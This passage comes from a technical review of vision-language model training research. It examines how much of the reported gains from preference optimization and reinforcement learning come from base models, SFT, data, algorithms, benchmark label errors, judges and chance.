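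$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{PQ} + Y_{QP}) - (Y_{PP} + Y_{QQ})\big]
$$

A positive value would mean that preference training works better when SFT has already made the specific chosen answers it uses more probable. Each wording appears equally often in the matched and mismatched runs, so a difference in quality between P and Q largely cancels. The researchers would have to check the answers' log-probabilities before the preference step, because fine-tuning on P could make Q almost as probable, leaving little difference to test. A further run that continued SFT for as long as the preference step would show the effect of additional training alone.

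### Later tests of on-policy answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues changed the chosen answers directly. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. In the first, the chosen answers came from existing datasets and the rejected ones were the model's own hallucinated answers. For the second, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and a classifier picked the one least likely to contain a hallucination as the chosen answer and the one most likely to as the rejected answer. In a comparison run, they replaced only the chosen answers with the datasets' ground truth. Both runs used standard DPO.

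| Stage | Chosen answers | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 55.0 | 61 |
| After round one | Dataset | 48.7 | 50 |
| After round two | Dataset | 24.3 | 48 |
| After round two | Model's own | 13.7 | 34 |
| After round two, without filtering prompts | Model's own | 19.0 | 65 |

The model's own answers work better on both benchmarks. The dataset's answers achieve 70 per cent of the second round's reduction on Object HalBench, but only an eighth of it on MMHal-Bench. Off-policy chosen answers again make training less effective, by varying amounts, but do not prevent improvement.

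The swap isolates the effect of the chosen answers better than OPA-DPO's ablation, because both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and rejected answers. The two kinds of chosen answer could still differ in length, detail or accuracy, since the researchers assumed comparable quality and did not measure it. The first round had also trained the model to favour dataset answers, which could have made those answers less off-policy by the second round and so reduced the difference between the runs.

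The last row shows that on-policy answers alone are not enough. The normal procedure discards prompts on which all five answers are correct or all five contain a hallucination. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data, but the trained model did worse on MMHal-Bench than it had before any preference training.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The researchers paired the model's 32 answers to each prompt in two ways. Training on pairs selected by outcome lowered the average score on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 75.8. Training on pairs selected with a rubric, a checklist of facts and requirements written for each prompt, raised it from 81.1 to 82.7. Both sets of pairs were on-policy, so the selection procedure accounts for the 6.9-point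 difference.

They also tried SFT before DPO, as in OPA-DPO, on pairs collected for the InternVL models. Compared with DPO alone, this gave a lower training loss and separated the chosen and rejected answers more reliably. Qwen therefore fitted the InternVL pairs better, but neither result measures whether its answers to new questions improved.

Answers that start on-policy may not stay useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared pairs sampled from LLaVA-1.5-7B before training with pairs sampled throughout training. The model scored at least four points higher on their index when trained on the continually refreshed pairs, with either plain DPO or OViP's own loss. This is consistent with a fixed set of pairs becoming off-policy as the model changes, although new sampling also produces more varied answers.

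### Fixing the dataset or fixing the recipe

A study that compares base models can hold one of two things constant:

| Design | What every model shares | What differs with the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | The same images, prompts and answers | How probable the answers are | Which model gains more from this file? |
| Fixed recipe | The same prompts, sampling settings, judge and selection rule | The answers, and often which prompts survive | Which model gains more from this procedure? |

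Wadhawan and colleagues trained six base models on VaPR, a fixed dataset whose answers came from LLaVA 1.5's own training data. The smaller gains of the Qwen models could therefore reflect greater distance from the data as well as less room for improvement. A fixed recipe for generating data from each model would have reduced that distance. Yu, Hong and colleagues provide 300,000 prompts and rubrics that could be used in such a recipe. These stay the same for every model, and each new model supplies its own answers for scoring.

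A fixed recipe can still give models very different data. Suppose a recipe samples five answers per prompt and, like Yu, Xu and colleagues, keeps only prompts with at least one good and one bad answer. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the recipe keeps a prompt with probability

$$
1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5
$$

That is 94 per cent for a weak model with $p = 0.5$ and 41 per cent for a strong one with $p = 0.1$. The same 10,000 prompts would yield about 9,400 pairs for the weak model and about 4,100 for the strong one. Randomly cutting the weak model's set to 4,100 pairs would make the two sets the same size, but the strong model's pairs would still tend to come from harder prompts.

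Running both designs together can show how much of the gain depends on the match between model and data. Two base models each generate a dataset by the same recipe, using only prompts for which both produce a usable pair, and each model then trains on both datasets. The average advantage of a model's own dataset over the other model's estimates the benefit of on-policy answers, while the average difference between the two datasets shows whether one is better for both models. Restricting the prompts makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the easiest prompts for the strong model and the hardest for the weak one, so the result may not hold for the full datasets the recipe would normally produce.

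## Attributing gains from reinforcement learning in visual reasoning

Research on visual reasoning mostly replaces preference pairs with questions that have a known answer, such as geometry problems. The model writes its own solutions during training, and a program checks the final answers. No judge has to compare two answers, but a higher score can still come from the base model, the training questions, the algorithm, or the SFT that many teams run before reinforcement learning.

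### Checked answers and the GRPO update

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the extra network PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, set it out in steps like these:

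1. The model writes $G$ answers to the same image and question. The studies below use between 4 and 16.
2. A program gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $R_i$. For example, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, give 90 per cent of the reward for a correct final answer and 10 per cent for the required format.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon_0$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

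$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon_0}
$$

4. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, by maximising

$$
\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(r_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Once $r_i$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ for a good answer, the clipped term stops rewarding further increases. Many implementations calculate the ratio for each token.

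Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of five answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The number of useful questions therefore depends on the base model, as it does when a model samples its own preference pairs, and on the group size. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight answers has a 57 per cent chance of containing both correct and wrong answers, and a group of sixteen has an 81 per cent chance.

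The SFT stage, often called a cold start, trains the model on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. This stage can raise the score by itself. It also changes which questions produce mixed groups, and the resulting model normally serves as the reference policy. If $s$ denotes the SFT stage, the score becomes $Y(b,s,d,a)$, and comparing the original base model with the final one varies $s$, $d$ and $a$ together.

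### Vision-SR1 and its retrained rival

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the reward depend on what the model sees. The model first describes the image, then reasons and answers, and earns the usual reward if the answer is correct. In a second pass, the same model gets only the question and its own description. If it still answers correctly, the description earns a reward too. The method calculates separate advantages for the two passes.

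The main competing method, Vision-R1, rewards only the answer and its format. Its developers had trained it on mathematics, so Li, Yu and colleagues retrained it on their own 47,000 examples, which also cover science and general questions about images. The scores below are plain averages over all seven benchmarks, as recalculating them confirms, although the paper lists them under a heading for mathematics and hallucination.

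| Base model | Before training | Vision-R1, retrained | Vision-SR1 | Gain reached without the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 11.6 of 13.3 points (87%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 9.2 of 10.7 points (86%) |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 1.6 of 5.1 points (31%) |

Without the retrained Vision-R1 for comparison, a reader could have credited the new reward with all 13.3 points on the 3B model. The released 7B checkpoint of Vision-R1 averages 44.5, which is 7.7 points below Vision-SR1, but retraining Vision-R1 reduces the gap to 1.5 points. The paper's discussion nevertheless quotes the released checkpoint's scores as the fair comparison.

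Most of MiMo-VL's gain, by contrast, comes from the new method. Li, Yu and colleagues don't say which MiMo-VL checkpoint they started from. It may already have been trained with reinforcement learning, which could explain why ordinary training added so little.

Not all of the 11.6-point average gain comes from better reasoning, either. Before training, the 3B model scores 27.1 on HallusionBench, whose questions are all yes/no, so random guessing would score around 50. Many of its answers probably failed for reasons other than poor vision, such as their format. Retraining Vision-R1 raises this score to 67.4, which accounts for about half of the average gain. The same run lowers the score on MATH-Vision, a test of competition mathematics, from 40.4 to 29.9.

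The size of Vision-SR1's gain at 7B also depends on which baseline measurement is used. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, Li, Yu and colleagues measured 33.5 for the 7B baseline, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured 51.8. Vision-SR1 scores 52.2, a gain of 18.7 points over the first measurement and 0.4 over the second.

An ablation splits Vision-SR1's remaining lead over the retrained Vision-R1 into two parts. It keeps the describe-then-answer format but removes the second reward and the separate advantages, which gives an average of 47.6 for the 3B model and 50.3 for the 7B model. Compared with the retrained Vision-R1, the format alone adds 0.5 points at 3B and loses 0.4 at 7B, although the paper's text reports a gain of about 1.0. The second reward and separate advantages together add 1.2 points at 3B and 1.9 at 7B.

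Those effects are small compared with the variation between runs. On VisNumBench, which tests estimates of quantities in images, the 7B model scores 43.0 in the retrained Vision-R1 run and 35.7 in the ablation, which uses the same rewards but a different prompt. That difference alone changes the seven-benchmark average by about one point.

The new reward was meant to stop the model from answering without using the image. To test this, Li, Yu and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly after a description that lacked enough information to reach the answer. Averaging their seven rates gives 8.4 per cent with the new reward and 9.1 per cent without it for the 3B model, and 8.7 per cent either way for the 7B model. The averages printed in the paper are higher and favour the new reward for both models.

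### What OpenMMReasoner's ablations separate

OpenMMReasoner released the data and checkpoints from each training stage, so readers can see how much each stage contributed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over the 12 scores in the paper's main comparison rises from 42.7 to 49.4 after SFT on 874,000 examples, then to 54.3 after reinforcement learning on 74,000. SFT therefore accounts for 6.7 of the 11.6 points, more than half of a gain that readers might attribute to reinforcement learning.

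Zhang, Wu and colleagues also varied the SFT data. These averages cover three benchmarks of visual mathematics:

| SFT data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3 |
| One checked solution per question, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.8 |
| One checked solution per question, from Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 |
| Eight sampled solutions per question, from Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.2 |
| The same, without easy or hard questions, depending on past accuracy | 51.3 |
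| Eight sampled solutions, plus image and text mathematics | 56.3 |

The choice of teacher matters much less than the number of solutions. The researchers attribute the rise from 50.5 to 55.2 to more varied answers, but the dataset also grew from about 59,000 examples to 583,000. They trained each model to convergence, so training on the larger set probably also took more updates. Filtering by difficulty also makes the effects of variety and dataset size hard to separate, because it reduces both.

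For reinforcement learning, they compared GRPO with two relatives. DAPO discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and sets separate upper and lower limits for clipping. GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, not one per token. They ran these from three SFT checkpoints, though not in every combination. The averages again cover 12 scores:

| SFT checkpoint | Before RL | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, 16 answers | DAPO, 8 answers | DAPO, 16 answers | GSPO, 16 answers |
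|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per question | 46.7 | 47.6 | | 49.2 | | |
| Eight solutions | 49.2 | | | | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Eight solutions plus mathematics | 49.4 | | 51.1 | 45.6 | 48.9 | 54.3 |

The ranking of the algorithms depends on the SFT data. DAPO with eight answers gains 2.5 points when it starts from the weakest checkpoint and loses 3.8 when it starts from the strongest. About a quarter of the gain comes from one MMMU-Pro score far above every other run's, but even without that score DAPO would still gain from the weakest checkpoint.

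The lower two rows cross two checkpoints with two algorithms, all at 16 answers. GSPO beats DAPO by 1.4 points from the checkpoint without added mathematics and by 5.4 from the one with it. The checkpoints' scores before reinforcement learning differed by only 0.2 points and did not predict this 4-point interaction.

An algorithm's settings also affect its results. When training starts from the strongest checkpoint, GSPO with eight answers averages 51.6, so doubling the group size adds 2.7 points, almost as much as replacing GRPO with GSPO (3.2). When training started from the middle checkpoint, raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 made GSPO collapse to 7.4, while DAPO lost only 0.3 points. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had good reasons to choose GSPO for their own recipe, but their results don't show that it is the better algorithm for another team's SFT model.

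### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is a well-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to rules and visual conditions absent from training, whereas gains from SFT did not. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's recognition of what was in the image.

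The reinforcement learning runs started from a model already trained with SFT, which the paper found necessary to stabilise the output format. The experiment therefore compares further SFT with reinforcement learning added after SFT. It also tests SFT on particular data. A model trained on one rule and one style of solution may memorise them, while SFT on varied solutions might produce a more flexible model.

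OpenMMReasoner's ablations support the narrower point that SFT results depend heavily on the data. SFT also raised the model's average on three text-only mathematics and science tests from 15.1 to 22.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.4, so the two stages contributed about equally. But the SFT data included text mathematics, and none of these tests changes a rule the model has just learned, so the results don't refute the original finding. A direct test would vary the number of rules and solution styles in the SFT data, keep the number of examples and updates equal, and then test each model on a new rule.

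*Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) shows that the benefit of more reinforcement learning data can depend on the SFT that came before it. Reinforcement learning on an off-the-shelf model peaked at a score of 0.695 with 10,000 examples and got worse with more. After SFT on the paper's own reasoning examples, the model kept improving as the reinforcement learning data grew.

### Where the gain sits in the network

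Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked inside trained models instead of comparing training recipes. They used three recipes with public checkpoints from each stage, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, and measured three abilities. Let $f$ be the model's answer, $i$ the image, $k$ a black image, $t$ a text description of the image, $p$ the question and $y$ the correct answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

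$$
\begin{aligned}
M_{\text{vis}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n \;\text{and}\; f(k_n,p_n)\neq y_n\big] \\
M_{\text{v2r}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n \;\text{and}\; f(k_n,t_n,p_n)=y_n\big] \\
M_{\text{rea}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(p_n)=y_n\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The vision score counts questions that the model gets right only when it has the image. The vision-to-reasoning score counts those it gets right from both the image and an equivalent description. The reasoning score is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

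| Recipe | Vision: base, SFT, RL | Vision-to-reasoning: base, SFT, RL | Reasoning: base, SFT, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38, 47, 42 | 46, 55, 61 | 63, 78, 78 |
| MMR1 | 38, 44, 50 | 46, 46, 54 | 63, 60, 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38, 40, 35 | 46, 56, 59 | 63, 81, 88 |

Average benchmark accuracy rises at every stage, but reinforcement learning lowers the vision score in two of the three recipes and adds nothing to OpenMMReasoner's reasoning score. Only the vision-to-reasoning score improves with reinforcement learning in all three recipes. A lower vision score doesn't necessarily mean that a model sees less well. If training makes it better at guessing without the image, questions it used to answer only with the image no longer count toward the score.

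To locate the gains, Li, Li and Zhou divided the language model's 28 layers into early, middle and late groups. They then copied groups from the reinforcement learning checkpoint into the SFT checkpoint, with no further training. Each cell gives the change from the SFT model in vision-to-reasoning, then in reasoning:

| Layers from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
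| Middle and late | +4, +3 | +5, +1 | +3, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Early only | +2, −5 | +10, +19 | 0, +4 |
| All | +6, 0 | +8, +2 | +3, +7 |

They conclude that the middle and late layers carry the transferable gains, since the hybrid that copies those layers improves both scores in all three recipes. Copying the early and middle layers works almost as well, so the evidence is weaker for the late layers than for the middle ones. The MMR1 results also suggest that the effects of the groups don't simply add up, since copying only the early layers raises the reasoning score by 19 points, while copying all the layers raises it by 2.

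A second test froze one group of layers during reinforcement learning with OpenMMReasoner's code:

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| RL, all layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Li, Li and Zhou write that the gains require changes to the middle and late layers, but the freezing results fit this claim poorly. Freezing the late layers gives the same reasoning score as full training, and vision-to-reasoning keeps 6 of its 8 points. Freezing the middle layers gives the highest reasoning score, though it harms vision the most. The SFT model's reasoning score is 26 in this test but 78 in the transplant test, so the two tests must have used different checkpoints or evaluation settings.

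These experiments can assign a gain to a stage, because the SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints share the same earlier training. They can't separate the effects of the data and the algorithm within that stage, because both change the same weights and a copied layer contains their combined effect. A model can also learn different skills from two runs that change the same part of the network. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) updated only the language model in two runs, one with real training images and one with gray canvases. The model learned to find an unnamed point in a plot only in the run with real images.

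### Training with the images removed

The gray-canvas run is a negative control that tests whether a gain depends on the images in the training data. Much of the gain on ordinary geometry problems does not depend on them. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K in four ways, three times each. Before training, the model answered 17.5 per cent of the test questions correctly with the real images and 9.0 per cent with gray canvases.

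| Training input besides the question | Gain with real test images (points) | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with gray test images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 | 72% | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 1.4 |

A model trained on gray canvases gained half as much as one trained on the diagrams. It still needed real images at test time to show that gain, so testing a trained model without images would have misleadingly suggested that it had learned from the images in training. With the 7B model, training on gray canvases produced 78 per cent of the gain from training on the diagrams, with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 92.

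Learning the answer format isn't enough to explain the improvement from training without images. On the 497 questions for which the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer, training without real images still recovered just over half of the gain.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with other controls. They trained on Geometry3K with blank images, with images from the wrong questions, and with the question text removed. The 3B model improved in all three cases, though ordinary training gave it the best average across benchmarks. In some settings, training on the corrupted data beat ordinary training. They suggest that some guesses contain sound reasoning and happen to reach the correct answer, and GRPO then reinforces that reasoning. Many diagrams contain enough information to solve the problem without the text, yet removing the text worked no better than removing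 the images. This suggests that the training made little use of the diagrams' content.

These results are directly relevant to Vision-SR1, whose training data include Geometry3K. The retrained Vision-R1 shows how much ordinary GRPO achieves on the 47,000 examples, but not how much of that came from their images. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mathematical gains may come from changes in the language model's habits rather than better vision. Running both methods with gray canvases in place of the images would show how much of the gains come from those changes.

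Training on blank images does not always raise accuracy. Ye and colleagues built a dataset of plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Answering requires finding that point in the image. On plots denser than any in training, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 74.0 per cent after 30 steps of training on real images, and to 87.5 per cent after 100. Training on blank gray images produced almost no gain. Over four pairs of runs, the difference in accuracy between real-image and blank-image training at 30 steps averaged 35.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

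A further experiment kept the real images but added captions from which the model could work out the answers. The model earned nearly full reward during training, but when tested on images alone it gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when trained without captions. Both runs used the same images, algorithm, reward and number of steps, so the captions caused the smaller gain, and the high training reward was not evidence that the model had learned the intended skill.

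The same team also mixed the plots with ordinary visual reasoning questions, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Training on ordinary data alone lowered accuracy on the dense plots by 1.0 point, while a mixture with one third plots raised it by 27.5 points and plots alone raised it by 33.0. But on held-out ordinary questions, training only on plots lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 41.9 per cent, while with the one-third mixture it was 51.9. The base model and algorithm did not change, so this is strong evidence that the data had an effect, although each mixture was run only once.

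### Text-only training and random rewards

Developers have also trained VLMs on text alone. *Magistral* (2025) reports doing this with reinforcement learning, starting from Mistral models that already had vision encoders. Scores rose by 5 points on MMMU and by 12 on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside the image. The largest improvements came on scientific questions that need textual reasoning. *VOLD* (2025) also transfers reasoning to visual tasks using only text, but it combines GRPO with distillation from a text-only teacher, so its gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

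Text-only training is a looser control than blank images because it changes the questions as well. In *LMM-R1* (2025), further reinforcement learning on multimodal data shortened a 3B model's answers and weakened its text-only reasoning, while training on text made its answers longer and more explicit. If models trained in these two ways differ on a visual benchmark, the cause could be the images, the subject matter or the length of the reasoning.

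Random rewards test whether a model can improve without being told which answers are correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained text models with rewards decided by coin tosses. Their performance could still improve, depending on the starting model and the information in the prompt. The proposed explanation is that some random updates happen to strengthen useful behaviour that the model could already produce. The same could happen in a VLM, but results from text models can't show how large the effect would be when the answer depends on an image.

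*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a narrower version of this control to a reward for directing a VLM's attention to the relevant part of an image. The control uses random patches with the same total area instead, and keeps them fixed for each image so that the model can learn to attend to them. If a model trained with the random patches improves just as much, the gain did not come from attending to the right part of the image.

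## How measurement, tuning and chance create false gains

A study that changes only one factor can still report a gain that isn't real. The benchmark's answers may be wrong, its questions may happen to suit one model, or the researchers may have tuned one method more carefully than another. Many published gains are only a few points, and each of these problems can produce a difference of that size.

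### Wrong labels and unreliable judges

POPE takes its answers from the object annotations in MSCOCO, a public image collection. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled all 500 images by agreement between two people. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 and 4.3 per cent of the "no" answers. Some of the ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

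These errors limit how high a model can score. A model that recognised every object perfectly but disagreed with POPE on half of the ambiguous questions would have an F1 score of about 89, given 1,500 questions of each kind. The best of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored 90.1. Most of Amirloo and colleagues' aligned models levelled off slightly lower, possibly as much because of the labels as because of the models.

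The errors also favour models that answer "yes" readily, because most of the wrong labels are "yes" for an object that isn't in the image. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the models again. The table gives averages over POPE's three sets of questions for six of the models. "MPO" marks versions trained with mixed preference optimization, a form of preference training.

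| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE (%) | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3 | 88.8 | 11 | 88.2 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8 | 89.4 | 5 | 90.6 | 15 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |

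The large changes in rank partly reflect how close the scores were, since only 4.4 points separated first place from last under the original labels. But the label errors also hid more than half of the gap between the 26B model with preference training and the one without it. The preference-trained model scores 1.3 points lower under the original labels and 3.1 points lower under the corrected ones. The errors also penalize alignment that makes a model more cautious, because about 140 of the 1,500 "yes" questions ask about absent objects and POPE counts a correct "no" to any of them as a mistake.

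MMHal-Bench relies on GPT-4, which judges answers without seeing the image. When Amirloo and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with 21 of 96. It had marked some correct answers as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference, and it had also accepted some false ones. Giving the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o, reverses some of the paper's results for LLaVA 1.6-7B with the POVID data:

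| Training | Text-only judge (MMHal-Bench) | Judge with the image (MMHal-Bench-V) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Online DPO | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |

With the text-only judge, online and mixed DPO seem to make the model worse. With the judge that sees the image, both improve it, and mixed DPO moves from last place to first. The two judges are different models, so access to the image may not be the only reason for the change, and differences this small on 96 questions could also be due to chance.

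A judge's prompt also affects its decisions. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) had two models check 8,386 published preference pairs and accepted a pair if either model approved it. With the same pairs and judges, adding two short examples to the prompt raised the number of rejected pairs from 568 to 1,254. Without a human check, nobody can tell which prompt gave better decisions.

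### Fewer hallucinations by saying less

A model can lower its hallucination rate without recognising image content any better, by leaving out uncertain details. For example, Yang and colleagues report that OPA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision on the hardest POPE questions from 89.1 to 95.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.6 per cent. Precision covers only the questions that the model answers with "yes", so a model can improve it by answering "yes" less often.

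These figures imply that the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" fell from 80 to 68 per cent, and that its F1 score fell from about 84 to 80. The result would look like a gain of 6.5 points if a paper reported only precision, but a loss of more than 4 if it reported only F1. Some of the additional "no" answers may have been right, because POPE's labels contain errors. Yang and colleagues describe the trained model as slightly conservative.

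Alqahtani and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways on preference data from HSA-DPO. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.9 per cent to between 25.1 and 26.9, while coverage of the objects present fell from 51.7 per cent to between 49.6 and 50.4. Which model did best depended on the measure. The base model had the highest F1 score on POPE. On AMBER, plain DPO had the fewest hallucinated objects, while the original HSA-DPO method had the fewest descriptions with a hallucination. A version with filtered and repaired data did best on Object HalBench.

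The trade-off appears across other methods too. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) compares ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On CHAIR, the share of captions with a hallucination had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of real objects mentioned (recall), so methods with fewer hallucinations tended to mention fewer real objects. The equivalent correlation on AMBER was 0.70. Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on CHAIR and kept recall, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

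Reporting recall or coverage next to the hallucination rate reveals the problem, but it doesn't show how much of a gain came from saying less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) proposes comparing the aligned model with its base model at the same recall. To do this, researchers can make the base model stop earlier by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer. Let $H_b(r)$ be the base model's hallucination rate at recall $r$, with $r_b$ for its normal recall. If the aligned model has a hallucination rate $H_a$ at recall $r_a$, the total gain splits into two parts:

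$$
H_b(r_b) - H_a = \underbrace{\big[H_b(r_b) - H_b(r_a)\big]}_{\text{from saying less}} + \underbrace{\big[H_b(r_a) - H_a\big]}_{\text{remaining gain}}
$$

Suppose alignment lowers a model's hallucination rate from 35 to 20 per cent and its recall from 52 to 48 per cent. If the base model hallucinates in 27 per cent of its answers when they are cut short enough to lower its recall to 48 per cent, then 8 of the 15 points come from saying less, and the other 7 need another explanation. Comparing the models at equal recall also avoids deciding how many missing objects are as bad as one invented object, which any combined score requires.

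A model can leave objects out of a caption even when it doesn't stop early. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* also reports that, for three preference-trained models with a large fall in recall, making the captions longer added few new kinds of object. These models had apparently become less likely to name certain objects at all, so a minimum answer length would not have corrected the comparison.

### How much difference chance can make

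A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its developers could have asked, and another selection would give different scores. If two models each hallucinate on a share $p$ of questions, and each answers its own independent set of $n$ questions, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between their rates is

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

A smaller observed difference could easily be due to chance. The third and fourth columns below use this formula. The last column uses a rule of thumb, explained later, for models that answer the same questions.

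| Benchmark | Questions or images | Margin at a rate of 50% (points) | Margin at a rate of 20% (points) | Same questions, rate of 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 14.1 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Object HalBench | 300 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| AMBER descriptions | 1,004 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| POPE, one set | 3,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

By the independent formula, even the 12-point advantage of UE-DPO over plain DPO on MMHal-Bench could be chance, while its 5.5-point advantage on AMBER is probably real. Yang and colleagues note that some papers use only 50 examples from Object HalBench. A sample that small would widen the margin of error to almost 20 points.

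POPE's margin of error is too narrow, because its 3,000 questions come from only 500 images. A model that misreads a dark or cluttered image may get several of the six questions about it wrong. If answers about the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 5\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin from 2.0 to about 2.4 points.

In practice, both models answer the same questions, so researchers can use a paired test. Questions that both models answer equally well or badly reveal nothing about which is better, and a paired test removes their contribution to the error. With $b$ for the number of questions on which only the first model hallucinates and $c$ for the number on which only the second does, the standard error of the difference is

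$$
\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}
$$

Take two models that hallucinate on 48 and 38 of MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, a difference of 10.4 points. The independent formula gives a margin of about 14 points, so the difference could be chance. The paired margin depends on how often the models disagree:

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both hallucinate | 34 | 18 |
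| Only the first hallucinates | 14 | 30 |
| Only the second hallucinates | 4 | 20 |
| Neither hallucinates | 44 | 28 |
| Paired 95% margin (points) | 8.4 | 14.3 |

If the models agree on most questions, the same 10.4 points become good evidence of a real difference, but pairing doesn't help if they often disagree. An aligned model and its base will probably agree on most questions, so paired tests are especially useful in alignment research. However, these tests require per-question results, and most papers publish only totals.

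In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured paired errors for many pairs of language models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. The paired margin is therefore about 30 per cent narrower than the independent one, and the table's last column uses this rule. Because the rule comes from language models, it is only a rough guide for VLMs.

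Sampling several answers per question and averaging the results can narrow the margin further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 11 points for independent tests, 8 for paired tests, and 2 to 4 for paired tests with averaging. Averaging reduces the variation from a model giving different answers to the same question, but not the error from having only 164 problems.

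### Why repeated runs give different scores

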